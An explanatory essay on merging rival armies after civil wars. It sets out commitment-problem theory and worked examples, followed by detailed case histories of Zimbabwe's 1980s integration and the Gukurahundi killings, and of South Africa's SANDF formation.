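# Merging rival armies after civil war

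## Why former enemies merge their armies

Military integration is the merging of forces that fought each other in a civil war into one national army. It is usually part of a peace settlement, alongside elections, an amnesty or a division of ministries, and accompanies demobilisation, the release of surplus fighters into civilian life. Lebanon, South Africa, Mozambique, Bosnia and Burundi have all tried it. *Uniting warring armies after a civil war sounds like a good idea* (Krebs and Licklider, 2016) reports that the political scientist Caroline Hartzell found provisions for it in nearly 40 percent of the peace settlements for the 128 civil wars between 1945 and 2006. Hartzell also found that no factor predicts a merger better than international mediation, so at least some of these mergers probably happened because mediators favoured them.

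Most of the theory behind merging rival armies starts from what is wrong with the usual alternative, in which the rebels hand in their guns while the government keeps its own. Merging can still seem strange at first. In *The Missing Links Between Military Integration and Civil War Resumptions*, Licklider (2017) recalls doubting the wisdom of bringing together people who had recently been killing one another and giving them weapons.

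### Why disarming is dangerous

War harms both sides, so some division of the stakes should exist that each would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) asked what stops the two sides from agreeing to it. One answer is the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one side will later be able to gain by breaking it. This can happen even if neither side is bloodthirsty and both agree exactly on who is stronger and what each of them wants.

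Fearon worked the problem out for two states, A and B, which divide a prize worth 1 in every period. A would win a war today with probability p₁ and, having grown, would win one tomorrow with the higher probability p₂. From tomorrow on, A will demand as much as B would rather concede than fight over, and no promise that A makes today can prevent it. The most A can do to buy B off is to let B have the whole of today's prize. B attacks anyway whenever

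δp₂ − p₁ > C(1 − δ)²

where C is B's cost of war and δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the two sides value tomorrow against today. Roughly, if B expects to lose a lot of power and war is not too costly, fighting now is rational. B need not fear that A will attack later. What B fears is the peace it will have to live with once A is strong.

Rebels who make peace have to give up their armies, unlike states that make peace with each other. Barbara Walter (1997) built a theory of how civil wars end on this difference in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*. When no court or police force can enforce the bargain, each side has to surrender the troops and territory it would need to enforce the bargain itself, or to survive if the other side cheats. By Walter's count, 55 percent of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 ended at the bargaining table, compared with 20 percent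 of civil wars. *Committing to Peace* (Walter 2002) traces much of the trouble to late in the process. About 62 percent of civil war negotiations between 1940 and 1992 led to a signed bargain, but the parties never carried out almost half of those bargains. These figures are hard to reconcile with the view that enemies in civil wars keep fighting because they cannot agree on anything.

Walter doubts that disarming in small, matched steps helps. However slow the schedule, each side eventually reaches a point where it can no longer defend itself alone, and an opponent who means to cheat can wait until then. A commander may reject even a plan that is 95 percent safe, because the remaining risk is annihilation. The new institutions meant to protect everyone are untested, and their first officials come from the two warring parties. Fearon makes a related point with two gunslingers, each of whom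 would most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. The threat of retaliation cannot deter either of them, because the first betrayal would kill the person who would retaliate.

Walter's own answer is an outside guarantor, a foreign state or organisation that supervises or enforces the settlement. The guarantor needs its own interest in the outcome, enough force to punish either side, and visible proof of resolve, such as troops posted at the assembly areas where fighters gather under a ceasefire. In 1993 UNITA, the rebel movement in Angola, refused to start demobilising until a United Nations force of 12,000 was in place. In *Committing to Peace* Walter adds that the two sides also need guaranteed shares of power in the first postwar government.

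Walter sees combining the forces as part of the danger, because each side gradually loses its ability to defend itself before the new army exists to protect it. A merger may make the final arrangement safe, but it does much less to protect the two sides while it is under way, so someone else has to protect them during those months.

Walter also treats the two sides as equally exposed, which understates the rebels' difficulty. In *Power-sharing, conflict resolution, and the logic of pre-emptive defection*, Chelsea Johnson (2020) points out that a government may stand its troops down but never fully demobilises, and that it enters the postwar election with the state's money and offices behind it. As the transition proceeds, the rebels learn more about whether they will lose, and they have fewer forces left to resist. The Angolan settlement was on schedule in 1992 when the incumbent finished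 well ahead in the first round of the presidential election. UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi, who still had an army, then abandoned the settlement.

### A worked example

A numerical example shows how much strength a merger has to preserve. Suppose that control of the state is worth 100 and that each side loses 10 by fighting. The rebels would win a war now with probability 0.5, so fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to them, and the same to the government. War therefore leaves the two sides with 80 in total, and any split of the 100 that gives each side more than 40, such as 50 each, is better for both than war.

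The difficulty is getting the government to deliver what it promises. After the settlement, as in Fearon's model, the rebels will get only what they could still win by fighting, because the government has no reason to concede more. The government can pay something before the rebels give anything up, but most of what it has to offer is years of future revenue and office, which it can't hand over on signing day. The example here assumes that this advance is at most 15.

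| Rebels' position after the settlement | Chance of winning a new war | What they could still win by fighting | Total with the advance | Choice, when war now is worth 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disarmed | 0.1 | 0 | 15 | Fight on |
| Merged on paper | 0.2 | 10 | 25 | Fight on |
| Merged with real strength | 0.4 | 30 | 45 | Accept |

The break-even probability is 0.35, since 0.35 × 100 − 10 + 15 = 40. Below that figure, the rebels keep fighting. The paper merger doubles their chances compared with disarming, but the chances are still below 0.35, so the war continues. The rebels need a share of the state's soldiers, weapons and commands large enough that whoever breaks the settlement would lose heavily.

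The government also gains from a real merger, keeping 55 instead of the 40 it would get from war. It would keep 85 if the rebels disarmed, so it has good reason to press for disarmament. But the rebels can make the same calculation and will not sign.

This argument depends on the government being able to pay no more than 15 up front. If it could pay 40 up front, the rebels could disarm completely without losing anything, and nobody would need a merged army. Under the limit, disarmed rebels would have to wait for 25 of the 40 they need, and the government would gain 25 by never paying it. An outside guarantor can make the promise believable if it can impose a penalty of more than 25 on the government for defaulting.

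Fearon and Laitin (2008), in *Civil war termination*, arrive at a threshold as well, by a grimmer route. In their model power-sharing always collapses at once and one side seizes everything. The rebels' share of the offices merely sets their odds of being that side. The winner then decides whether to pay a cost, k, to eliminate the loser for good. Three incapacities lock together here: neither side can promise not to grab power, the winner cannot promise to spare the loser, and a loser who survives cannot promise not to rebel again. Killing the loser is then, in their words, "a matter of prudence rather than passion". So long as the winner finds elimination worth its cost, a power-sharing deal that both sides prefer to war exists only if

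2c ≥ pd + k(1 − pδ)

where c is what a round of fighting costs each side, p is the chance that the round ends in stalemate, d is the loser's suffering per round after elimination, and δ again weighs the future against the present. When defeat is terrible enough, the right-hand side wins and the war goes on. Even when the condition holds, the parties are only gambling on who will end up with everything.

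Stable sharing becomes possible once k is so high that the winner would rather leave the loser alone. Fearon and Laitin have in mind rebels with good guerrilla terrain or a loyal population to fall back on, but a strong position inside the national army could plausibly have the same effect. Until k reaches that level, raising it makes sharing less attractive, because the winner will still move against the loser and incur the cost. A partial merger may therefore be worse than none. Fearon and Laitin list attempts to integrate military forces, along with disarmament, among the dangerous moments, since either side can cheat partway through.

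### How a merger might keep the peace

A merger addresses the commitment problem most directly by letting former rebels keep the power to resist. Glassmyer and Sambanis (2008), in *Rebel—Military Integration and Civil War Termination*, argue that settlements fail because demobilised rebels lose their bargaining power and the government can then go back on its word. Mergers are one attempt at a self-enforcing agreement, which holds without an outside enforcer because neither side would gain by breaking it.

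Merging armies can fail in two opposite ways. Paine stresses that former rebels inside the army keep weapons they can use to overthrow the government as well as to protect themselves. Paine's example is Chad, where a 1979 agreement split the presidency, the vice-presidency and the defence portfolio among the three main warring parties and called for a merger of their forces. The merger may instead leave the rebels with no power to resist. Johnson argues that when ordinary fighters join the national army, their old leaders lose their most valuable bargaining chip, the ability to go back to war. The soldiers now get their pay and orders from the state. In the earlier example, the leaders would get 0.2 instead of the 0.4 they thought they had agreed to.

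Another argument treats the merger as a costly signal, an act so risky for anyone who plans to cheat that performing it is evidence of good faith. This idea is central to the theory of military power-sharing, in which a settlement divides posts or places in the army between the former enemies. Matthew Hoddie and Caroline Hartzell (2003), in *Civil War Settlements and the Implementation of Military Power-Sharing Arrangements*, studied the 16 peace agreements between 1980 and 1996 that shared or divided military power, and found that peace was more likely to last where the parties carried out those terms in full. Admitting former enemies to your own barracks and giving some of them commands is much riskier than signing an agreement to do so, and Hoddie and Hartzell take the completed act as a credible signal. In the book *Crafting Peace*, Hartzell and Hoddie extend the theory to economic, military,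 political and territorial power, and find that the strongest settlements share or divide all four. This makes sense because a general's post gives little protection to a group whose enemies control the treasury, the courts and its home province.

Johnson's objection to the signalling argument seems to me-too many concessions.

 

[Correction: the one-sentence paragraph just above is a drafting slip and should be deleted. The text continues here.]

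Johnson objects that many other concessions require just as much sacrifice. A government can also show good faith by granting a blanket amnesty or inviting peacekeepers, so signalling alone does not explain why the army in particular should matter. A signal also reveals what a government intends now, whereas the commitment problem concerns what it will have an incentive to do later, when its intentions may have changed. The signal is weaker when foreigners press for the merger and pay for it, because the government then gives up less.

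Mergers might also let each side watch the other. Officers who share a headquarters can see troop movements, ammunition stores and payrolls, which makes a surprise attack harder to prepare. This helps most when one side might wrongly fear an attack, and less when the other side really is planning one. In Fearon's model, the two sides fight even though they understand each other perfectly, and a warning is of little use to people who can no longer act on it. A government can also keep its most dangerous units, such as a presidential guard, outside the merged army, where the former rebels can't watch them.

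Former enemies also merge their armies to give veterans jobs. Unemployed veterans are easy recruits for anyone who wants to restart the war, and an army can pay, house and occupy them. A summary of Glassmyer and Sambanis's work by GSDRC, a research service on governance and development, concludes that mergers work more as an economic mechanism than as a security one. If so, civilian jobs might do as well, and the summary leaves open whether mergers add to civilian programmes or replace them. An army has a limited number of places, and Krebs and Licklider (2016), in *United They Fall*, doubt that mergers usually employ many of the likely troublemakers. Ordinary soldiers may not be the main danger anyway. None of the eleven mergers Licklider reviewed collapsed through violence among the new recruits, but civilian politicians did create new violence in some of the countries.

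Finally, a mixed army may serve as a symbol of unity. If people who were killing one another can share a barracks, civilians can presumably share a town council. Licklider asked specialists on the eleven cases whether they had observed any of five proposed mechanisms, and this one, the wider legitimacy of integration, was the only one that even a few said they had seen. It is also perhaps the hardest to observe, so their answers are weak evidence. A mixed army can also become a symbol of division if the public sees one side giving the orders and the other doing the menial work.

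Two objections apply to every mechanism. First, Krebs and Licklider argue that the political conditions that allow a deep merger are the same ones that allow peace. In that case, the merger is a sign of peace and contributes little to it. Second, the bargain binds only those who made it. *Peace for our time*, a critique of commitment theory, argues that settlements leave out some armed groups and that it is a mistake to treat a government or a rebel movement as a single actor. For example, a merger that satisfies a rebel commander may enrage a deputy who got no post.

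### Choices in building the merged army

A clause ordering two armies to merge leaves open almost all the details that determine whether the weaker side ends up at 0.2 or 0.4. In their policy brief *Misplaced Faith in Military Integration after Civil War* (2016), Krebs and Licklider compare mergers by whether one side supplies most of the soldiers, whether the units are mixed, and whether one side dominates the senior ranks. An army can do well on one measure and badly on another.

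Equal shares of the merged army protect the smaller force best, which is why the larger one resents them. Proportional shares look fairer, but the parties must then agree on what to count. Counting fighters rewards whichever side enlists the most people before registration day, and counting the population behind each side can lead to disputes over the census. Headcount is also a poor measure of power, since a third of the infantry and none of the artillery may give a side very little strength in a fight.

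The parties must also decide whether fighters join individually or in groups. Bloc integration brings a force into the army as whole units under its own commanders, so the force keeps its power to resist but can also leave as easily as it joined. Individual integration spreads fighters across mixed units, which are harder to turn against anybody but give a lone former rebel little protection if the rest of the platoon turns hostile. Starting with blocs and mixing them later is a natural compromise, but Walter's objection still applies because at some point in the mixing the weaker side loses the ability to defend itself, and both sides can foresee this.

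Absorption means one force keeps its structure and rules and takes in members of the others. It is quick, and the country has a working army throughout. But the newcomers enter an institution whose regulations, schools and promotion boards belong to their old enemies. Building a new force under new rules avoids this problem but takes more time and money, and the state may have no reliable army for a while.

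The ranks that former rebels receive depend heavily on which standards the army uses and who applies them. A guerrilla commander may have years of combat experience but little schooling, so a rebel colonel may qualify only as a sergeant under a professional army's entrance standards, even if everyone keeps to the agreement. Incumbent officers on the board that assigns ranks have an incentive to grade the newcomers down. If each side grades its own people, the army ends up with too many colonels. Foreign military advisers can mediate between the two sides, which is one of the more useful things outsiders can do short of fighting.

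Johnson distinguishes merging troops from sharing senior posts in the high command, the officer corps or the defence ministry, and uses the term military power-sharing only for the latter. Of 124 settlements signed between 1975 and 2015, 52.4 percent provided for merging troops and only 18.5 percent for sharing senior posts. Johnson expects sharing senior posts to hold rebel leaders to a settlement and merging troops to make no difference, and the study's statistical tests support this. But a senior title may carry little power, as when a deputy chief of staff controls no budget, ammunition or postings. A post that lapses at the first election only postpones the loss of power that the rebels feared at the start.

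## Zimbabwe, where one party took over the merged army

The white minority government of Rhodesia declared independence from Britain in 1965 to avoid giving the black majority equal rights, and two nationalist movements took up arms against it. Joshua Nkomo's Zimbabwe African People's Union (ZAPU) had an armed wing called the Zimbabwe People's Revolutionary Army (ZIPRA). The Zimbabwe African National Union (ZANU) split from ZAPU in 1963 and later came under Robert Mugabe. Its armed wing was the Zimbabwe African National Liberation Army (ZANLA). When the country became independent as Zimbabwe in April 1980, the Rhodesian army, ZIPRA and ZANLA were all still in the field and undefeated (Howard 2024, *Black Soldiers in the Rhodesian Army*).

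According to Stapleton (2021), in *The Creation and Early Development of the Zimbabwe Defence Forces (ZDF) 1980-93*, the two guerrilla armies had prepared for different wars. ZIPRA, backed by the Soviet Union, favoured a small professional force. In Zambia it built a conventional brigade to invade once guerrilla attacks and sanctions had weakened the government. ZANLA followed Chinese doctrine and worked through the villages from bases in Mozambique, winning peasants over at all-night meetings and punishing those who refused to help. This required many more fighters. ZANLA recruited mostly among the Shona, the largest ethnic group, while ZIPRA drew mainly on Matabeleland in the south-west, home of the Ndebele minority.

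| Force | Loyal to | Strength in early 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Rhodesian army and air force | The white minority government | About 17,000 regulars and 58,000 territorials (men liable to call-up) |
| ZANLA | ZANU, under Mugabe | About 21,000 in the country and 5,000 in Mozambique |
| ZIPRA | ZAPU, under Nkomo | About 8,000 in the country and 9,000 in Zambia |

By 1979 more than 80 percent of the Rhodesian army's regulars were black, according to *A Dream to be Deferred*, an account of the first elections by the Zimbabwean news outlet CITE. Most of them served in the Rhodesian African Rifles, a regiment whose officers were nearly all white.

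ZANLA and ZIPRA had already failed to merge once. Chakawa (2021), in *From Connemara to Gukurahundi Genocide of the 1980s in Zimbabwe*, describes violence between them in Tanzania in the 1970s and the collapse of a joint force, the Zimbabwe People's Army. They also sometimes fought each other inside Rhodesia for the rest of the war.

### The question that Lancaster House postponed

Britain opened peace talks at Lancaster House in London in September 1979. Nkomo and Mugabe attended as a single delegation, the Patriotic Front. Nkomo repeatedly asked to discuss the future army, because ZIPRA was the smaller force and he expected ZANLA to dominate any army formed after an election. The conference left the matter to the first elected government.

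Kriger explains each party's reasons in *Guerrilla Veterans in Post-War Zimbabwe*. The Rhodesian commanders had made clear before the talks that they would not accept any interference with their forces before the election. The guerrilla leaders would not give up their armies while the Rhodesian one existed. The Patriotic Front proposed starting on a new army and police at once, but under a governing council that it would dominate. British officials would have liked to disband all three armies and start again, but they knew nobody would agree, and they argued that a short election campaign was no time to rebuild the state.

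Both sides stayed armed during the ceasefire, and a Commonwealth force of about 1,160 monitored it. The guerrillas were to gather in sixteen assembly areas with their weapons and their own commanders. The Rhodesian forces could still move around the country, and some in the Patriotic Front feared that the assembly areas were a trap where the Rhodesians would bomb their men.

ZANLA's commanders hedged against this by sending their most seasoned fighters into the countryside to campaign and, if the ceasefire failed, to resume the war. They made up the numbers in the camps partly with teenage helpers. Estimates of how many fighters stayed out range from 4,000, the official British figure, to the 9,000 or 10,000 given by ZANLA's intelligence chief. ZIPRA's commanders ordered all but about 1 percent of their men into the camps. Observers disagreed about how much ZANLA's fighters intimidated people,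 but ZIPRA certainly gained nothing by complying more fully.

Mugabe's party, now called ZANU-PF, won an outright majority in February 1980, which gave it the right to design the army. Nkomo had wanted to agree on terms while his force still had bargaining power. He now depended on what Mugabe chose to give him, a clear case of the commitment problem. The Commonwealth monitors also left soon after the election, just as the merger was starting and the weaker side most needed an outside guarantor.

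### Building one army from three

Mugabe, who was also defence minister, placed a Joint High Command with commanders from each force over the three existing command structures. NZPA-Reuter's *Mugabe appoints former arch-foe as military chief* reported in April 1980 that the joint command would be headed by General Peter Walls, who had led the Rhodesian war against the guerrillas.

Stapleton writes that the three forces had 65,000 personnel in total, of whom 35,000 would form the Zimbabwe Defence Forces and 30,000 would return to civilian life. That total must leave out most of the Rhodesian territorials. Kriger adds that the government at first promised every guerrilla a place and turned to compulsory demobilisation only after fighting had broken out.

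The first attempt at merging the armies began in March 1980, before independence, and ended after three months. Rhodesian and British instructors took 600 men from each guerrilla army and began training them to the standards of the Rhodesian regulars. Guerrilla officers had to sit the Rhodesian selection tests, which included a written paper. A British instructor told Kriger that perhaps two or three of the forty or so ZIPRA officers in one group would have passed, and came to think the tests were a poor way to judge men who had done the same job in different circumstances. At Llewellin Barracks, near Bulawayo, the trainees mutinied almost daily. On 7 May soldiers of the Rhodesian African Rifles arrested about 400 of them and took them to prison.

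Its replacement owed much to the British Military Advisory and Training Team (BMATT), which arrived in April 1980 at the new government's invitation. BMATT grew from 35 people to 167 in 1981. Whitaker points out in *The 'New Model' Armies of Africa?* that Britain had been training the armies of newly independent countries for thirty-five years, most notably in Kenya and Zambia.

BMATT dropped the Rhodesian standards and let the guerrilla leaders nominate their own candidates for officer and sergeant. Stapleton puts the number at 450 from each guerrilla army, and Kriger puts it at about 150. The candidates took aptitude tests in English and mathematics. Future officers then took a course of about a month, usually in classes of thirty with ten men from each of the three armies. Guerrilla commanders from colonel upwards skipped the tests and became senior officers automatically. Ordinary fighters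 mostly came straight from the assembly areas, and each new battalion of 1,000 to 1,500 men was half ZANLA and half ZIPRA. The Rhodesian African Rifles, the specialist units and the air force stayed largely as they were until after August 1981.

BMATT cared more about political balance than about military quality. Its first deputy commander, Rupert Smith, told Kriger that "we didn't want it to be efficient". He described trying to find out which guerrillas were owed favours by their leaders, so that those men could have suitable ranks. BMATT feared that a commander without a good post might stage a coup.

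Until November 1980 battalion commands went to the candidates who performed best, and ZIPRA men won most of them in the first nine battalions. After that, posts alternated between the two forces. If one battalion had a ZIPRA commander and a ZANLA deputy, the next would have the reverse, and so on down the ranks. Smith said the decision was his, though others attribute it to Mugabe. Equal shares gave ZIPRA more posts than its numbers would have justified, but fewer than it had been winning on merit. The peace settlement did not provide for this arrangement, so it would last only as long as the government wanted.

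### The fighting at Entumbane

The merger moved slowly. By the end of 1980 fewer than 15,000 guerrillas had joined the national army, according to The Standard (2016), a Zimbabwean newspaper. In mid-October the government moved some of the guerrillas still waiting to join into low-cost housing in the cities. In Entumbane, a township of Bulawayo, the move put armed ZANLA and ZIPRA fighters in neighbouring camps.

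In November a ZANU-PF minister, Enos Nkala, told a rally in Bulawayo that Nkomo was the enemy, and fighting broke out at Entumbane. The fighting killed 58 people, mostly civilians caught in the crossfire, according to *Factional fighting flares up in Zimbabwe*, a February 1981 report in The Christian Science Monitor. Mugabe sent in the Rhodesian African Rifles to stop it, and the new mixed battalions stayed intact.

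The mixed battalions had 11,000 troops by the following February, when some of them split along party lines and their soldiers fought each other. The fighting spread through Entumbane, other camps around Bulawayo and Connemara barracks in the Midlands. Mugabe had just moved Nkomo from the home affairs ministry to a much weaker post, and some soldiers blamed the new fighting on this demotion.

Who started the killing at Connemara is still disputed. A former Rhodesian soldier told Chakawa that ZIPRA men had emptied the armoury at midnight and shot ZANLA men in their beds. A ZIPRA veteran who had worked in communications said that he had learned of a ZANLA plan to kill ZIPRA men that night, and that his side had decided to strike first. Another witness traced the killing to a quarrel between two commanders in the barracks bar. Chakawa found no ZANLA survivor of Connemara to interview, so the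 testimony lacks their side. If the ZIPRA veteran's account is true, the attack was pre-emptive, but the account also favours his own side.

The grievances are better established. ZIPRA veterans at Entumbane complained about the delays, their living conditions and favouritism towards ZANLA. There were also rumours that ZIPRA men disappeared after joining the army. A fighter who believed this had good reason to keep his rifle and stay out of the army, whatever rank it offered him.

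Mugabe again relied on his former enemies: the 3,000 men of the Rhodesian African Rifles, a largely white air force, and white police and army reservists. They crushed the rebellion. The government suppressed the death toll, but Howard reports widespread claims that hundreds died. During the war Mugabe had threatened these soldiers with reprisals. Black veterans told Howard that they had fought for him because professional soldiers owe loyalty to the government of the day. The historian Luise White judges that their intervention "saved the new state".

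This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the merger kept the peace. The mixed battalions broke apart under strain, and the regiment that restored order had kept guerrillas out. Its officers had advised BMATT against admitting them, partly because they feared indiscipline.

The government then disarmed everyone who was still waiting. ZANLA's last armed stronghold surrendered on 15 May 1981, and ZIPRA surrendered its last weapons on 19 May, according to Reuters' *Former women members of Nkomo's ZIPRA forces train for integration*. Those who left received Z$185 a month or a lump sum of Z$4,440. One former minister said the lump sum was more than enough to buy a township house at the time. Kriger found that many ZIPRA veterans later stopped collecting the money because turning up for it made them easier to find.

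### How the party captured the army

ZANU-PF's hold on the army had been growing since independence. Walls resigned in mid-1980 after Mugabe refused to make him a full general, and white officers soon left too. Former guerrillas took their places after shortened training. ZANLA's Rex Nhongo became head of the armed forces, with ZIPRA's Lookout Masuku as his deputy. The government also arranged for about 150 officer candidates to train in Nigeria. A visiting Nigerian delegation had held talks with ZANU-PF officials but not with ZAPU.

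Much of the remaining shift toward ZANLA happened because it had more fighters left to enlist. The two forces could join in equal shares only while each had enough men to fill its half. Late in 1981, by a British count, 5,468 ZANLA fighters were still waiting to join, compared with 3,068 from ZIPRA. A British adviser reported that ZIPRA was running out of men and that one of the three battalions then forming was entirely ZANLA.

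Mugabe also created units outside the balanced scheme. In February 1981, after a failed attempt on his life, he formed a Presidential Guard, which grew from a battalion into a brigade. He then created 5 Brigade, which 106 North Koreans trained in ZANU-PF's eastern heartland. North Korea also supplied artillery and armoured vehicles. Nearly all the brigade's soldiers were ZANLA veterans. They had six hours of political instruction a week, much of it spent chanting slogans, and at the 1982 independence celebrations they unfurled a banner calling on people to lay down their lives for Mugabe.

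Stapleton thinks the rebellion of February 1981 probably influenced Mugabe's decision to form this brigade, and dates his visit to North Korea to October 1981. But one of the British letters Stapleton cites about North Korean military aid is from September 1981, so the decision must have come before the visit. Other histories date the agreement with North Korea to October 1980, before the first fighting at Entumbane. If they are right, Mugabe was planning a party brigade while BMATT was still sharing out battalion commands, and the rebellion later gave him a justification for it.

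A part-time militia followed in 1982 and grew to around 20,000 members, and in practice it worked for ZANU-PF, mainly against ZAPU. By 1986 the armed forces had about 50,000 regular personnel, well above the planned 35,000. The state had been paying old fighters to leave while recruiting new ones whose loyalty it trusted more.

### Matabeleland and the Unity Accord

In February 1982 the government announced it had found large arms caches in Matabeleland and accused ZAPU of planning a revolt. Mugabe dismissed Nkomo and three other ZAPU ministers. The authorities charged Masuku, the merged army's second-in-command and its most senior ZIPRA officer, with treason, and Nkomo fled the country.

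ZIPRA soldiers began to desert with their weapons. Nehanda Radio (2012) attributes this to disillusionment and fear, with little political purpose; some men imagined plots to poison them in the army. Some deserters went back to the bush and attacked officials and foreign tourists. South Africa, then under white rule, tried to exploit the trouble by forming a rebel group known as Super-ZAPU. Few ZAPU veterans joined, but South Africa was backing a far more destructive rebellion in neighbouring Mozambique, so Mugabe's government had some grounds for alarm.

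According to Chakawa, the army first sent 2 Brigade to hunt deserters in part of the Midlands. Some of the brigade's soldiers came from ZIPRA, and the government soon replaced it with 5 Brigade because officials doubted 2 Brigade's loyalty.

Between 1983 and 1987 the campaign against the dissidents killed some 20,000 people in Matabeleland and the Midlands, most of them civilians. 5 Brigade, 3,500 strong, destroyed crops and houses, beat and executed people in public, and forced Ndebele and Kalanga villagers to sing ZANU-PF songs in Shona through the night. A former soldier told Chakawa that troops would gather a family, ask where the dissidents were, shoot one person if nobody answered, and then ask the rest. The dissidents also killed villagers who refused them food. The campaign is known by 5 Brigade's motto, Gukurahundi, a Shona word for the rain that washes away the rubbish. Chakawa,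 among others, calls it genocide. Stapleton stresses that other army units took part too.

The killing ended with the Unity Accord of 22 December 1987. ZAPU merged into ZANU-PF, Nkomo and other ZAPU leaders received senior government posts, and Mugabe became executive president. The dissidents surrendered under an amnesty that also covered the soldiers who had done the killing. Victims got no compensation and no public admission of guilt. For about a decade Zimbabwe was close to a one-party state.

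### Did the merger prevent a wider war?

A three-sided civil war looked quite possible in 1980 but did not happen. The case that the merger helped prevent it is strongest for the whites. Some senior Rhodesian officers appear to have planned a coup to stop an elected African government taking power, though the order never came. Keeping their regiments intact, with Walls at the top, gave white officers a reason to wait and see, and many of them then emigrated. The promise of a place in the army also gave tens of thousands of armed guerrillas a reason to wait. In February 1981 ZAPU's leading politicians and commanders tried to stop their men from fighting. They had little success, but the attempt suggests that ZAPU was not set on war.

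However, Smith thought that none of the three sides wanted a war in 1980, because the whites were tired of fighting, ZANLA suspected that ZIPRA was the better army, and ZIPRA feared the Rhodesians. All of that would have been true without a merger. The long wait in neighbouring camps also gave the rivals their best opportunity to fight. The merger probably helped to keep the peace through 1980, but from February 1981 the peace depended on the government's ability to defeat ZIPRA and had little to do with giving the rivals a share of the army.

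5 Brigade does not fit well with the harsher view that the merger gave Mugabe the means of repression, since he built it outside the merger from his own veterans. Without the merger he would still have had about 26,000 ZANLA fighters and the state's money to arm them. The withdrawal of 2 Brigade suggests that a mixed unit can restrain a government, because soldiers may refuse to attack their own side's supporters. But a government can get around this restraint by raising new units, as Mugabe did within about two years.

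The merger dismantled ZIPRA. By mid-1981 its fighters had handed in their weapons and were either scattered through mixed battalions or on their way home. Their old commanders no longer had any ZIPRA units to call out. In terms of the earlier worked example, ZIPRA entered the merger with roughly the 0.4 that makes peace worth accepting and soon had 0.2 or less.

Nobody outside the country punished Mugabe for this. The Lancaster House agreement contained no terms on the army for him to break. BMATT could advise but not punish, and it stayed in Zimbabwe throughout the killings. When American and British diplomats warned Mugabe that accepting North Korean help could endanger a $250 million American aid package, he replied that Zimbabwe had to show it was non-aligned, and went ahead.

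## South Africa, where seven forces became one

South Africa's merger began fourteen years after Zimbabwe's, as another white minority government gave way to a black majority. Since the early 1960s, the armed wing of the African National Congress (ANC), uMkhonto we Sizwe (MK, "Spear of the Nation"), had been fighting apartheid, the system of white rule and forced racial separation. The government legalised the ANC in 1990, and four years of negotiation led to the first election open to all races, in April 1994. The ANC won 62.65 percent of the vote and Nelson Mandela became president. As in Zimbabwe, the largest guerrilla movement now governed, but in South Africa the old regime's army ran most of the merger.

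Seven forces went into the new South African National Defence Force (SANDF). The South African Defence Force (SADF) had defended apartheid, while MK and the Azanian People's Liberation Army (APLA), the armed wing of the smaller Pan Africanist Congress (PAC), had fought against it. The other four were the armies of Transkei, Bophuthatswana, Venda and Ciskei, black "homelands" that the apartheid government had declared independent. *Demobilisation in the Context of the Formation of the South African National Defence Force*, a thesis chapter based partly on interviews with officers from both sides, cites early-1990s estimates that the SADF had 77,400 active troops and MK about 10,000. The researcher Laurie Nathan predicted in 1991 that the SADF would simply absorb MK.

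Officers from the rival forces planned the merger before the election, an opportunity Zimbabwe's officers did not have. *The Critical Component* (Higgs 1998) describes a joint council, with six working groups beneath it, that MK's Siphiwe Nyanda and the SADF's Georg Meiring took turns chairing. Proposals went up through so many layers that one participant called the process "utterly frustrating", but it also kept former enemies working together for months.

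The interim constitution set out three phases. Integration meant bringing everyone from the seven forces into one army. Consolidation meant giving former guerrillas "bridging training" for the ranks they had received. Rationalisation meant cutting the army to a size the country could afford, which the Defence Department later put at 70,000. Because the cuts came last, nobody had to accept them before joining.

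The compulsory redundancies never happened. About 3,000 people a year left anyway, thousands of the expected guerrillas did not turn up, and members of parliament feared that redundancies would fall mainly on black soldiers. Keeping those who stayed was expensive. By Higgs's figures, personnel costs rose from 18 percent of the defence budget in 1989–90 to 45 percent in 1997–98.

### Counting the guerrillas

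Each force submitted a list of its people for the Certified Personnel Register, which determined who legally became a member of the new army, the SANDF. The forces first submitted 127,545 names: 82,705 from the SADF, 27,801 from MK, 6,000 from APLA and 11,039 from the four homeland armies. MK and APLA could add names until October 1996, and they added 8,219.

| Force | Names on the register | Joined the new army | Still serving in November 2004 |
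|---|---|---|---|
| SADF | 82,705 | 82,705 | 37,233 |
| Homeland armies | 11,039 | 11,039 | 5,402 |
| MK | 32,156 | 14,791 | 9,313 |
| APLA | 9,864 | 6,421 | 4,244 |
| Total | 135,764 | 114,956 | 56,192 |

The total of 114,956 is misleading because it automatically includes every SADF and homeland soldier. Of the 42,020 guerrillas on the register, 21,212 joined the army, just over half. The government made 9,809 demobilisation payments to people who were too old, ill or poorly educated to serve, people who preferred to leave, and, in 677 cases, the families of the dead. The remaining 10,999 never turned up.

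Many of the missing had probably never been soldiers. The guerrillas had fought under false names, and their commanders had kept few records. Nobody had defined what a guerrilla was, so it was unclear whether the word covered someone who had hidden fighters at home or a teenager who had thrown stones at the police. MK's regional commanders also listed members of the Self-Defence Units, township groups that MK had helped to train. Major Mbatha, a former MK officer, said, "Because we trained them, that made them MK."

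Both movements also had a reason to list as many people as they could, since a longer list gave them a stronger claim on the new army. Tsepe Motumi, an MK veteran who became a defence official, said that some people in MK padded the list for this purpose. Higgs, drawing on Motumi's work, estimates that no more than 12,000 MK members had formal military training, well under half the number MK eventually listed.

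The register also left out real fighters. Some had refused to give their names in the early 1990s because they feared for their lives. Their fear was reasonable, since in 1993 the security forces raided APLA's Johannesburg office and took a list of its members. When government auditors later checked a sample of cases, they could not find a third of the APLA names or 6 percent of the MK names on the register.

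General Reich, a former SADF officer, set up a committee to question people who said they had been missed. He asked them to draw the camp where they had trained. Some applicants told him that they had pulled the pins out of grenades with their teeth, which he thought they had learned from a film. The committee's questions probably exposed impostors. MK, APLA and BMATT, the British advisory team that had earlier worked in Zimbabwe, all had members on the committee, but a former SADF officer still had a large say in who counted as having fought against the SADF.

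### One guerrilla's way into the army

According to Mbatha's account, army buses collected MK members in 1994 from points outside the townships, because SADF staff feared that residents would stone the buses. By the time the buses reached Wallmannsthal, the main assembly area for MK, the passengers had composed a song about joining the SADF.

At the camp, staff registered the newcomers, checked their identity papers and schooling, and had them medically examined. The old forces thought an officer needed ten or twelve years of schooling, but many guerrillas had left school to fight. SADF medical experts and MK psychologists argued over how to test for ability instead, and BMATT eventually wrote a test. General Andrew Masondo, who had come from MK, described a nine-point scale on which candidates needed at least three to join and six to qualify as officers.

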